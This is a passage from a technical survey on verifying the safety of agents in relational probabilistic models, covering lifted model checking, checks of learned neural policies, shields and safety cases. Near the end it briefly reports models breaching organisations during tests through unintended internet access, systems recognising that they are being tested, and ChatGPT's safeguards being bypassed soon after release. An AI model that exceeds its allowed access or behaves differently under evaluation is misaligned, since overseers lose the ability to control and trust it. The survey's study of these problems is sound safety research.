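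The algorithm first looks for one policy that works for every MDP in the family. It sets up a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions and an opponent chooses, at every step, which MDP determines the outcome. The opponent can switch MDPs between steps, as if someone moved the chair while the robot was driving. A policy that reaches the required probability in this game also reaches it in every MDP in the family.

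If the game gives no such policy, the algorithm makes the problem easier by letting the robot choose the MDP at every step. If the robot still can't reach the required probability, no MDP in the family has a suitable policy. Otherwise the algorithm splits the family in two and repeats both tests on each half. In one of the paper's examples, with two MDPs, the game has a value of 0.6 and the easier problem has a value of 0.8. If the required probability is 0.5, one policy works for both MDPs, and if it is 0.9, neither has a suitable policy. If it is 0.7, the algorithm would have to split the family, because 0.7 lies between the two values.

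The result is a policy tree. Its branches split the family of MDPs by properties such as whether the chair stands on the left, and its leaves hold policies or the statement that none exists. In one benchmark, 246 policies cover 94 million MDPs. Finding these policies took less than 30 minutes, while checking the MDPs one at a time covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours.

Every leaf has a guarantee, but it covers only a finite family fixed in advance, whose members all share the same states and actions. A tree for rooms with one chair gives no guarantee for larger rooms or more chairs.

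A different line of research, also called "lifted model checking", studies families like this one. In software engineering, a product line is a set of related programs that share code and differ in optional features. Twenty independent features give more than a million variants. Lifted model checking of a product line labels each transition with the features that enable it, checks all the variants in one computation, and returns those that satisfy the property. Andriushchenko and colleagues represent their families similarly, as a variation on what they call feature MDPs. Here "lifted" means that an analysis for one program applies to a set of programs. The features are usually not interchangeable, and the computation need not use variables that stand for objects.

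### Learning from small instances

Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the best behaviour is often the same for instances of every size, even when the probabilities differ. They use Storm to find optimal policies for one or a few small instances, then learn a decision tree from the states these policies visit and the actions chosen there. The tree tests the state, for example by checking whether a variable exceeds some number, and each branch ends in an action, so the tree can be used as a policy for instances of any size.

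In their introductory example, the agent passes through k stages. Within a stage, it can advance from position 0 to position 1 or stay, and from position 1 it can go back or leave the stage. Leaving any stage but the last leads to a dead end with probability 0.5. The tree learned from k = 1 tests only whether the position is greater than 0. Under this tree, the agent advances from position 0 and leaves from position 1. This is optimal for every k, although the probability of success, 0.5 to the power k − 1, becomes tiny as k grows. In this case, the tree is simple enough to prove optimal by inspection.

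Azeem and colleagues tested the method on 21 combinations of a model, a property and a parameter that they increased. The trees were near-optimal in 13 of them. In two of the other eight, the trees did better than a statistical method that samples many random policies and keeps the best. Learning a tree usually took less than five seconds. In the dining philosophers model, each philosopher needs two forks to eat but shares them with neighbours. The tree still guaranteed that somebody eats when there were 34 philosophers, a size that Storm could not handle within its limits of one hour and 8 gigabytes.

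The failures show how little a good result at one size may reveal about the next:

| Test | Setting | Best possible probability | Probability with the learned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man gets caught (lower is better) | 5 steps | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| All stations send without a collision | 3 stations | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 |
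| Mars rover task, with a varying transition probability x | x = 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

A strategy for keeping Pac-Man safe for five steps is not enough to keep him safe for 25. In the network test, the tree checks only the stations that existed in the small instances. The rover's tree cannot react to a change in x because it checks the state and not the transition probabilities.

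One can still evaluate the tree at any particular size, because computing the probability for one policy is easier than finding the maximum over all policies. Azeem and colleagues computed this probability exactly in all but four cases, where they used simulation. An exact result is a guaranteed lower bound on the maximum for that size, so it can establish "at least" claims in the sense of Yang and colleagues, but not "at most" claims about every policy. It also doesn't show how the policy performs at other sizes. If Azeem and colleagues had tested Pac-Man only with five steps, the policy would have appeared perfect.

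An argument that carries over from one size to the next is missing. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) adds one for systems without probabilities. In one example, a robot must travel back and forth between the two ends of a track while wind pushes it by up to one step in either direction. The positions of the ends are parameters. The method solves a few short tracks, generalises the solutions into one program, and then proposes a proof made up of an invariant (a condition that stays true in every step) and a ranking function (a measure of the remaining distance to the goal). It checks both for all parameter values at once. If the check fails, the method gets a track for which the proof does not work, adds it to its examples, and tries again. This loop may never end, because the problem is undecidable.

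A probabilistic counterpart would combine a learned policy with an upper or lower bound that holds for instances of every size. The section on proofs gives an example, the three-line certificate for the stuck part. A learning method could use small instances to propose such certificates, and pCTL-REBEL could check them.

### Choosing a method

Counting works better for many identical agents with no relations between them, particularly if they act at the same time. pCTL-REBEL is better when relations between objects matter and the horizon is short.

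| Method | What varies | What it returns | Does one result hold for every size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pCTL-REBEL | Number and names of objects | Abstract states that satisfy a pCTL formula | Yes, with a step limit or a goal that needs few objects; otherwise only up to the state bound |
| Symmetry reduction | Nothing, since it merges the states of one model | Verdicts and probabilities for that model | No |
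| Cutoffs | Number of similar agents | A verdict | Yes, if someone has proved a cutoff for that class of systems |
| Counter abstraction for swarms | Number of agents of each kind | A verdict or no answer | Yes, if there is a verdict |
| Foreplan | Number of indistinguishable objects | A policy and its expected reward | No, each size needs its own run |
| Policy trees | Transition probabilities, within a finite family | A policy for each member, or a proof that none exists | No, only for the listed members |
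| Product-line model checking | Optional features | The variants that satisfy a property | No, only for the listed variants |
| 1–2–3–Go! | Numerical parameters, including size | A policy | The policy applies to every size, but without a guarantee |
| Synthesis by Maderbacher and Bloem | Whole-number parameters, without probabilities | A program with a proof | Yes, if the loop ends |

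## Checking policies that were learned

pCTL-REBEL computes probabilities for the best possible policy, which a trained agent seldom follows. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error with numerical rewards. It usually produces a neural network, a function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the agent's action in each state. There are three ways to apply a lifted check to such an agent: bound what any agent could do, restrict the model to the agent's own policy, or use the computed probabilities to limit the agent's actions.

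### Bounds that hold for every agent

An "at most p" result holds for every policy, so it covers an agent that remembers the past, acts at random, observes only part of the state or is still learning. Nobody has to examine the agent's weights, and the only condition is that every action it can take is in the model.

For example, suppose that every move, successful or not, breaks the block it lifts with probability 0.001. Only one block moves per step, so starting from any arrangement of intact blocks, the probability that some block breaks within ten steps is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996. The formula

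$$P_{\le 0.01}[F^{\le 10}\, broken(X)]$$

is then true for any number of blocks and any agent.

This bound is useful because the harm comes from chance, and the agent can do little to make it more likely. Usually an agent can also cause harm directly. If block a must stay off block c, the maximum probability of breaking this rule within three steps is 0.972 in the four-block example from the background section, because some policy puts a on c as fast as it can. A trained agent that never tries to put a on c breaks the rule with probability 0. The bound of 0.972 is correct for this agent too, but it is too high to show that the agent is safe.

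Giving an agent more actions can raise the maximum but never lower it, so these bounds tend to get weaker as agents become more versatile. Longer horizons weaken them too. In the example with breakable blocks, an agent that moves intact blocks for 1,000 steps breaks at least one with probability 0.63.

### A policy written as relational rules

A tighter bound requires information about what the agent actually does. If its policy is a list of relational rules, this information fits directly into the model. Take an agent that has learned to put a on b with two rules:

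1. If cl(a), cl(b) and on(a,Z) hold, do move(a,b,Z).
2. If cl(X), cl(Y), cl(b) and on(X,a) hold, do move(X,Y,a).

If neither rule applies, the agent does nothing. The first rule puts a on b when both are clear, and the second removes a block from a. To restrict the model to this policy, replace the general move rule by two special cases:

| Facts before | Facts after, with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|
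| cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z) | cl(a), cl(Z), on(a,b) |
| cl(X), cl(Y), cl(b), on(X,a) | cl(X), cl(a), cl(b), on(X,Y) |

As before, nothing changes with probability 0.1. Now consider again whether a can land on c. Regression looks for an outcome that produces on(a,c). The first rule produces only on(a,b). The second produces on(X,Y), but X cannot be a, because different terms in a rule denote different objects. The fact on(a,c) can therefore be true after a step only if it was true before. One round of the algorithm finds no new states, which proves

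$$P_{\le 0}[F\; on(a,c)]$$

for every starting arrangement in which a is not on c, with any number of blocks and no step limit. For the same harm, the bound over all policies was 0.972 after only three steps.

The restricted model may still leave choices open. Suppose c is on a, a is on d, and b and e are clear. The second rule moves c onto e, and a is on b after two steps with probability 0.81, the chance that both moves succeed. Without cl(b) in the rule, Y could also be b. Putting c on b would cover the target and reduce the probability of finishing within two steps to 0. An agent that chose between b and e at random would succeed with probability 0.405. The algorithm takes the maximum over the remaining choices, so it would report 0.81 however the agent chose between b and e. This is cautious when checking an "at most" bound on harm, but it can make an "at least" claim about success wrong.

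The order of the rules also matters. Suppose the agent has a third rule, used only when the first two don't apply, that moves any clear block onto any other. If the model ignores the order, a seems able to land on c even when a, b and c are all clear, although the agent would actually follow its first rule and put a on b. The third rule can move a onto c only if b is covered. There are four such cases, because the block on b may be a itself, c, the block under a, or some other block. The check should find the danger in these cases, where it is real.

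Yang and colleagues suggest combining their algorithm with relational reinforcement learning, which can produce policies in this form. The trees that Azeem and colleagues learned are also readable rules, but they test numerical variables instead of relations between objects.

### Why a neural network breaks the symmetry

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, for instance one group of numbers for each block. Block d always uses the fourth group and block e the fifth. Each group has its own weights, so the network may act differently when d and e change places.

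When c is on a, the network might move c onto e, which lets it finish within two steps with probability 0.81. If we swap the names d and e everywhere, a lifted checker treats the result as the same case, because only a and b appear in the property. But the network now receives different inputs. If it moves c onto b instead, its probability of finishing in time is 0, and the checker would have to assign two different values to one abstract state.

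The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because the network may choose an action in one state but not the renamed action in the renamed state. A checker then has to examine every arrangement instead of one per class.

One remedy is to sort the blocks before passing the arrangement to the network. A small program could order the towers by height and by the positions of a and b, number the other blocks in that order, and translate the chosen move back into the original names. All arrangements in a class would then produce the same input, so the policy would be symmetric and a checker would need to query the network only once per class. But the sorting would have to be part of the agent, not just of the check, and training would probably have to use it as well. The checker also could not leave out irrelevant blocks, since the network could react to any of them.

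### Building the Markov chain of a trained policy

Most existing tools don't use symmetry. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that connects reinforcement learning software to Storm. It starts from the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds the states to which this action can lead, and repeats the procedure for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, in which only chance remains:

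$$P(s,s') = T(s,\pi(s),s').$$

Storm then computes the probability of reaching the bad states. Since there are no choices left, the maximum and minimum probabilities are equal, and the different conventions for "at least" bounds no longer matter.

The chain can be much smaller than the MDP. From the arrangement with c on a, the two-rule policy reaches only three states, although five blocks have 501 arrangements. Gross and colleagues report similar reductions for some of their trained networks, using a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

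| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Seconds to build | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | about 5 | 0 |
| Atari game Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 | 0 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| The same, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| The same, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | failed |

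The policy still reaches most of the states on the grids, so the main saving is in transitions, which fall from 119 million to 29 million on the 10 × 10 grid. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for this grid but could check the chain. Each run covers one grid with two obstacles, so a result for the 11 × 11 grid may not hold on a 12 × 12 grid or with a third obstacle.

The method also works for stochastic policies, where the probability of going from s to s' is the sum of π(a|s) T(s,a,s') over all actions a. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a way to check such policies that also only queries the trained network and does not limit the horizon. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a medical model to find bounds over the full MDP and to check the Markov chain of one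 policy.

COOL-MC also has a feature that suggests a way to lift a neural policy. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. COOL-MC then allows every action that the policy would choose at any of these levels, and computes the best and worst probabilities over the allowed actions. One could treat block names the same way. In each arrangement, one would allow every move that the network would choose under some renaming of the unnamed blocks, translated back to the original names. The set of allowed moves is symmetric and includes the network's own choice, so the maximum probability over these moves is an upper bound on the network's risk. Unlike sorting, this does not change the agent, but it requires querying the network on every arrangement. That takes 394,353 queries for eight blocks, which is feasible, but 59 million for ten. The bound would also be loose if the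 network treated the unnamed blocks very differently from one another.

### Grouping states for a neural policy

Querying a network state by state is impossible if the states are continuous, as with the position and speed of a vehicle. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) study networks that control such systems. From a single starting state, the possible runs over k steps form a finite Markov chain, because each step has finitely many outcomes, but a region of starting states gives infinitely many chains. They therefore group the states into regions and build a finite MDP whose choices cover the differences within a region. The maximum probability of failure in this MDP is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every starting state in the region.

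Their later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extends this to networks that pick actions at random. For each region, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest probability with which the network chooses each action. If the network chooses a risky action with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and that action fails half the time, the action contributes between 0.05 and 0.15 to the probability of failure in the next step. When the interval is too wide, the method splits the region. Both papers limit the number of steps and describe the system by a fixed set of numerical variables instead of a growing set of objects.

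*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removed the step limit for systems whose variables are bounded integers. The method groups all states that satisfy the same predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, into one abstract state. An abstract transition exists if at least one real state in the group allows it and the network chooses the corresponding action there. Checking this requires a solver that can reason about neural networks.

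The method begins with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others. If the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state is within the required limit, the policy is safe, because the abstraction contains everything that the policy can do. Otherwise the method examines the dangerous paths in the abstraction, starting with the most probable ones. There are three ways in which the danger may not be real:

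- The system does not allow a path.
- The system allows the path, but the network would choose a different action along the way.
- Each path is possible, but the paths start from different real states, so their probabilities don't add up for any single start.

In each case the method adds predicates that separate the states it had wrongly merged, and tries again. It always ends because there are finitely many states, although in practice it can run out of time or memory first. It can also narrow the probability to an interval by moving the limit up or down in steps of 0.05.

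Earlier work by Vinzent and co-authors between 2022 and 2024 used the same kind of abstraction without probabilities. It treated every chance outcome as something an opponent could choose, so one very unlikely accident was enough for a policy to count as unsafe. Vinzent and colleagues found that adding probabilities makes the abstraction only slightly slower to compute, but makes it much harder to check whether a danger is real.

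The experiments covered 32 combinations of a task, a network and its settings. In the blocks world, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks lie there. In a sliding puzzle, tiles may move to unsafe positions by chance. In a transport task, a truck with more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Every run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes.

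| Task | Runs | Completed | Probability of reaching an unsafe state, in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 5 | between 0.17 and 0.41 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | between 0.27 and 0.30 once, at least 0.95 four times |
| 8 blocks | 5 | 4 | at least 0.95 every time |
| Sliding puzzle with 8 tiles | 8 | 2 | at least 0.95 both times |
| Transport | 4 | 0 | (none) |

These probabilities are for the worst starting state. Most completed runs found dangerous policies, and the lowest upper bound from any completed run was 0.19, so the experiments don't show how well the method can certify a policy that almost never fails. Runtime depends strongly on network size. For three otherwise comparable four-block policies, it rose from 18 seconds with 16 units per layer to 33 seconds with 32 and about two hours with 64. Restricting the network's choices to actions that are possible in the current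 state makes learning easier but verification harder, and only 4 of the 13 runs with this restriction finished.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only one run succeeded, in which Storm took 180 seconds to check a six-block policy that their own method checked in less than 80. This comparison is weaker than it may seem, because the model checkers had to simulate the network's internal calculations as part of the model. COOL-MC, which the experiments did not include, avoids this by querying the network from outside.

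All of these runs used a fixed number of objects. Each network accepts only one number of inputs, so going from four blocks to six required a different network and a new check.

### Networks that accept any number of objects

A graph neural network can handle any number of blocks because it uses the same weights for every block. It represents the blocks as nodes of a graph and connects two nodes if one block sits on the other. Each node starts with a few numbers that record whether the block is clear and whether it is a or b. In every layer, each node combines its own numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The network then scores each possible move using the nodes of the blocks involved, and the agent makes the move with the highest score.

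This design restores the symmetry that an ordinary network breaks. Renaming the unnamed blocks renames the nodes but does not change the calculation, so the highest-scoring move is the original one with its blocks renamed. (If moves tie, a program that always takes the first one in a list would make the choice depend on names again.) For a fixed number of blocks, a checker can therefore query the network once per class, without sorting.

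A network of this kind with only a few layers may allow a true lifted check. With two layers, a node's numbers depend only on blocks up to two places away in its tower. The score of moving X from Z onto Y then depends on at most seven blocks: X, the three blocks below it, Y, and the two blocks below Y. These seven can form only finitely many patterns, however many blocks there are in total. One could run the network on each pattern and sort the patterns by score. Since the agent always makes the move for the first pattern present in the current state, the network would become an ordered list of relational rules, like the two-rule policy above. The patterns would have to record where a tower ends, and the list could be long, but it would describe the network exactly for any number of blocks.

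The translation fails if the network also adds up the numbers of all nodes and uses this total in its scores, because the total can depend on how many blocks there are. For example, a network could put a on b whenever there are at most 12 blocks and put a on c whenever there are more. Tests with up to 12 blocks would miss the fault, but any test with 13 would reveal it. A network that can run on any number of objects may therefore still behave badly for some numbers of objects.

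The counter machine in the section on proofs showed that no algorithm can always decide, for all sizes at once, whether a bad event is possible. No network design can remove this limit, because only one instruction applies at each step of that machine and it makes no difference which free object the instruction uses. Any agent that keeps acting therefore carries out the same computation, however simple its policy is. A general method for all sizes has to restrict the rules of the world, the horizon or the property as well as the network.

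### Shields built from a lifted answer

A shield restricts the agent's actions while it trains or runs, so nobody has to analyse the network. In the simplest case, the shield blocks any action that could lead to harm. To keep a off c, it only has to reject actions of the form move(a,c,Z). Every other move leaves a off c, so the maximum probability that a ends up on c is 0 over all remaining policies, for any number of blocks. The shield therefore turns the weak bound over all policies into a strong one that covers every network, including one that is still learning.

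When harm depends on several steps, the shield needs probabilities. Suppose that failing to get a onto b within two steps is the harm. Before pCTL-REBEL removes the actions from its rules, the second round contains

- 0.81 : move(X,Y,a) ← cl(X), cl(Y), cl(b), on(X,a), on(a,Z).

A shield that requires a success probability of at least 0.8 would let the agent move c from a onto e. It would block a move of c onto b, because success would then be impossible in the remaining step. The same rule works for any number of blocks.

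To avoid harm without a particular goal, a shield needs the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after each action, but pCTL-REBEL computes only maxima. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would not be enough, because the catch-all rule creates incorrect low values, which would then come first in the list.

Probability limits also create a problem for shields in general. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that a shield cannot always enforce such a limit without interfering with some safe policies. For example, suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. In either room it can take a safe action or one that certainly causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. An agent that acts harmfully only in the left room stays within the limit, while one that does so in both rooms causes harm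 with certainty. When an agent is in the left room, the shield has no way to determine what it would have done in the right one. Blocking the harmful action would interfere with the first agent, which satisfies the limit, but never blocking it would let the second agent exceed the limit.

A shield can avoid this uncertainty by assuming that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. This guarantees the limit. In the experiments, however, such a shield allowed the same actions as one that tolerates no risk at all, which is further evidence that bounds over all policies are often too weak to be useful. Heck and colleagues therefore developed shields that keep track of which risky choices they have already allowed and accept another only if the worst combination stays within the limit. For one agent in a drone delivery task, with a limit of 0.2, they report:

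| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Judges the added risk of each step separately | 0.240 | about 100% |
| Tolerates no avoidable risk | 0 | 20.7% |
| Tracks earlier choices, built during use | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Tracks earlier choices, built from logs | 0.200 | 65.6% |

The two tracking shields enforced the limit, but judging each step separately did not. The tracking shields also allowed far more actions than the shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. The tests used only fixed MDPs, with 15 to about 87,000 states.

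### Shields that learn or look only one step ahead

These shields need a model of the whole system. Two of the designers of pCTL-REBEL worked on a shield that needs less. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, describe the immediate dangers by logical rules with probabilities, for example that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

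$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If an arm chooses with equal probability between two moves that are safe with probability 0.9 and 0.3, the shield changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.75 and 0.25. This raises the probability of a safe step from 0.6 to 0.75. The arm can still choose the dangerous move, so this shield lowers the risk without enforcing a limit.

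Yang, Marra and colleagues tested their shield in two grid games and a car racing game, with five training runs for each setting. With noisy sensors, agents using it broke the safety rules 51.3% less often than unshielded agents and 24.5% less often than agents with a shield that simply rejects actions. In car racing, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia.

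Looking further ahead helped but soon became expensive. In the Pac-Man game, the shield compiles its rules into a circuit, whose size grew rapidly with the number of steps:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to evaluate | Violations (relative scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

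*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the longer look-ahead with a learned estimate. The agent chooses between options, which are short routines such as "drive to the next crossing". An option's safety is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option may unfold. An option with three steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 therefore has a safety of about 0.970. A second network learns to estimate each option's safety from experience, and the shield uses the estimate to adjust how often the agent chooses that option.

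On the larger of two city maps, learning the estimate during training reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same options. With an estimate learned beforehand, violations were close to zero. These tests used correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and fixed maps. Ascari and colleagues also proved that the true safety of an option is well defined and that repeated updates with a known model reach it exactly, if options have a maximum duration. But the shield uses the network's estimate, which may be too high in situations that were rare in training.

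If the rules of the world are known and an option is a short list of relational rules, a lifted checker could compute the option's safety instead of estimating it. The option's step limit would keep the checker's lists finite, and the result would hold for any number of objects. The agent that chooses among the options could still be any kind of neural network.

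## From a verified model to a safety claim about an agent

Checkers and shields give guarantees about a model, but the people who deploy an agent want a guarantee about a real warehouse or computer network. Extending the guarantee to the real system requires an argument with further premises, which safety-critical industries call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

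Suppose the claim is that a robot arm will break a part within its next 100 moves with probability at most 0.1, whatever policy it follows. As in the earlier example with breakable blocks, each move in the model breaks the part it lifts with probability 0.001. Over 100 moves, the maximum probability is about 0.095, so the formula

$$P_{\le 0.1}[F^{\le 100}\, broken(X)]$$

is true if all parts start intact. The same claim about the real arm needs support for up to five premises:

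| Premise | Evidence that can support it | What a proof cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The transition probabilities are right | Repeated trials, with a confidence bound | Whether the trials resemble the deployment |
| The agent perceives the relations correctly | Tests of its cameras on known arrangements | Conditions that nobody tested |
| No state exceeds the state bound | A proof from the rules, and a count of the objects at the start | Whether somebody carries in another object |
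| The agent has only the modelled actions | Verified control software, and attempts to get around it | Routes that nobody knows about |
| The property captures the harm | Accident records, and review by the people affected | Harms that the model's vocabulary cannot describe |

This property has a step limit, so it does not need the state bound.

A bound over all policies covers agents that act on poor information, but only while their actions stay within the model's rules. The move rule, for example, applies only when the part to be lifted has nothing on top of it. If the camera misses a small part on top and the arm lifts the lower one anyway, the small part may fall, and the model has no rule for this. One remedy is to add a rule for such attempts, with its own probability of breakage.

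Shields depend on perception more directly. The shield described earlier keeps block a off block c by rejecting every move of a onto c. If the camera has a 1% chance of mistaking c for d on each attempt, independently of the others, an agent that tries to put a on d 50 times will put it on c at least once with probability about 0.39.

The premise about actions failed in tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration let models that were supposed to have no internet access reach real organisations.

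The last premise is the hardest to test, because a formula can mention only relations that somebody put into the model. If the arm drops a part on a worker's foot and the part stays intact, broken(X) remains false.

### How small errors add up

If the true probability of breakage is 0.002 per move instead of 0.001, the probability over 100 moves is 18.1% instead of 9.5%, and the claim about the arm is false. An error of 0.001 is easy to make. If engineers test 1,000 moves and see one breakage, their best estimate is 0.001, but they can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.0047. At that upper limit, the probability of breakage over 100 moves is 38%.

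Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a breakage is at most 0.001 per move would take 2,995 moves without one. Showing with the same confidence that the risk over 100 moves is at most 1% would take nearly 30,000.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions, but add that this may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The conclusion is only probable because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of passing the test. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without an intervention.

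Rules with variables make better use of the data. With ten blocks, a grounded model has 720 versions of the move action, and testing each version 2,995 times would take about 2.2 million trials. If the blocks are alike, a trial with any of them helps estimate the same probability.

The saving disappears if the parts are not alike. Suppose that a tenth of the parts break with probability 0.01 whenever the arm moves them, while the others never break. Trials with randomly chosen parts would again give an estimate of 0.001, and the checker would report a maximum breakage probability of 9.5% over 100 moves. But a policy that happens to move only fragile parts will break at least one with probability 63%, even though the reported maximum is supposed to hold for every policy.

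### Intervals instead of single numbers

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability and computes the worst case within the ranges. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which allows any set of possible distributions for each action. For an upper bound on harm, the update becomes

$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)}\; \max_{p \in I(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_t(s'),$$

where I(s,a) contains all the distributions that fit the ranges. For a guaranteed probability of success, the inner maximum becomes a minimum.

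The inner maximum is easy to compute. Every outcome first gets its lowest permitted probability. The remaining probability then goes to the outcomes in order of harm, starting with the most harmful and filling each up to its upper limit until none remains.

Take the stuck part from the section on proofs, where each pull broke or freed the part with probability 0.01 each, so that the maximum probability of an eventual breakage was 0.5. Suppose that the engineers know only that each of the two probabilities lies between 0.005 and 0.02. In the worst case, a pull breaks the part with probability 0.02 and frees it with probability 0.005. The maximum is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. A lifted certificate can still prove this bound for any number of parts:

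- 1.0 ← broken(a)
- 0.8 ← stuck(a)
- 0.0 ← ∅

One round with the worst probabilities gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.975 × 0.8 = 0.8, so no value rises.

The rules of Yang and colleagues carry one fixed probability per outcome, so pCTL-REBEL as published cannot use intervals. The change needed to support them looks modest. The algorithm would have to keep the values of the different outcomes separate until it has joined them all, and then choose the worst-case probabilities. The incorrect rules that joining produces would still be harmless, because they give some outcome too low a value, which can never raise the worst case. An interval attached to a rule with variables also stays the same when objects are renamed, so the symmetry argument behind Theorem 1 should still hold.

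Intervals can be too pessimistic when the same unknown probability applies to many events. Suppose a part falls to the left with an unknown but fixed probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise falls to the right. Harm occurs if one part falls left and the next falls right. The true risk is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An interval MDP allows p to differ between the two falls, so the worst case is p = 0.6 for the first and p = 0.4 for the second, which gives a risk of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This matters especially for relational models because a single rule covers many events.

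The intervals hold only with some confidence. If a model has ten intervals, it is enough for each to hold with 99.5% confidence for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence. The final claim then includes both a confidence level and a bound on the probability of harm, such as "with 95% confidence, the probability of harm is at most 0.1".

No interval covers an outcome that is missing from the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably satisfies a specification for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the robot arm, even an ε of one in ten thousand would raise the bound over 100 moves from 9.5% to 10.4%, just above the limit of 10%. But a proof cannot supply ε, and neither can trials if the missing outcome occurs only in untested situations.

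### One object, a thousand objects, a thousand sites

Suppose that each of 1,000 objects fails with probability at most 0.001, independently of the others. The probability that at least one fails can be as high as

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A safety claim that bounds the risk for each object can therefore hold even when the probability that at least one object fails is above one half. As with the 100 boxes in the section on proofs, the property has to be stated for the family of objects as a whole.

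Without independence, the probability of some failure could be anywhere from 0.001, if all the objects fail together, to 1, if exactly one fails each time. But for small risks, assuming independence makes little difference to this kind of claim. To keep the family's risk to 1%, each object's failure probability can be at most 0.00001005 if failures are independent, and 0.00001 if nothing is known about how they are related.

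Independence matters far more when harm requires several safeguards to fail. Two detectors that each miss 1% of dangerous inputs will both miss a dangerous input with probability 0.0001 if their errors are independent, but with probability 0.01 if they miss the same inputs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) warns that methods that assume independence can severely underestimate risk when an agent chains several tools together. Its method instead computes the risk by optimising over joint probability distributions.

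The same arithmetic applies to deployments. A lifted result may cover every possible warehouse, but it applies to each one separately. If 1,000 warehouses each have a 1% risk of an accident, we should expect about ten accidents. A safety claim therefore has to state how many copies of the agent will run, and for how long.

### Can a world model be good enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to provide guarantees of this general kind. Their "guaranteed safe AI" combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check. A relational MDP, a pCTL formula and pCTL-REBEL would be a small example of these three components, and Dalrymple and colleagues name pCTL as a possible specification language. They also require the world model to include all future effects relevant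 to the specification, if feasible by overestimating what can happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can miss serious faults. Test results carry over only if the test situations resemble those in use, and this condition fails when a system can recognise that it is being tested. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

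Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His best example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

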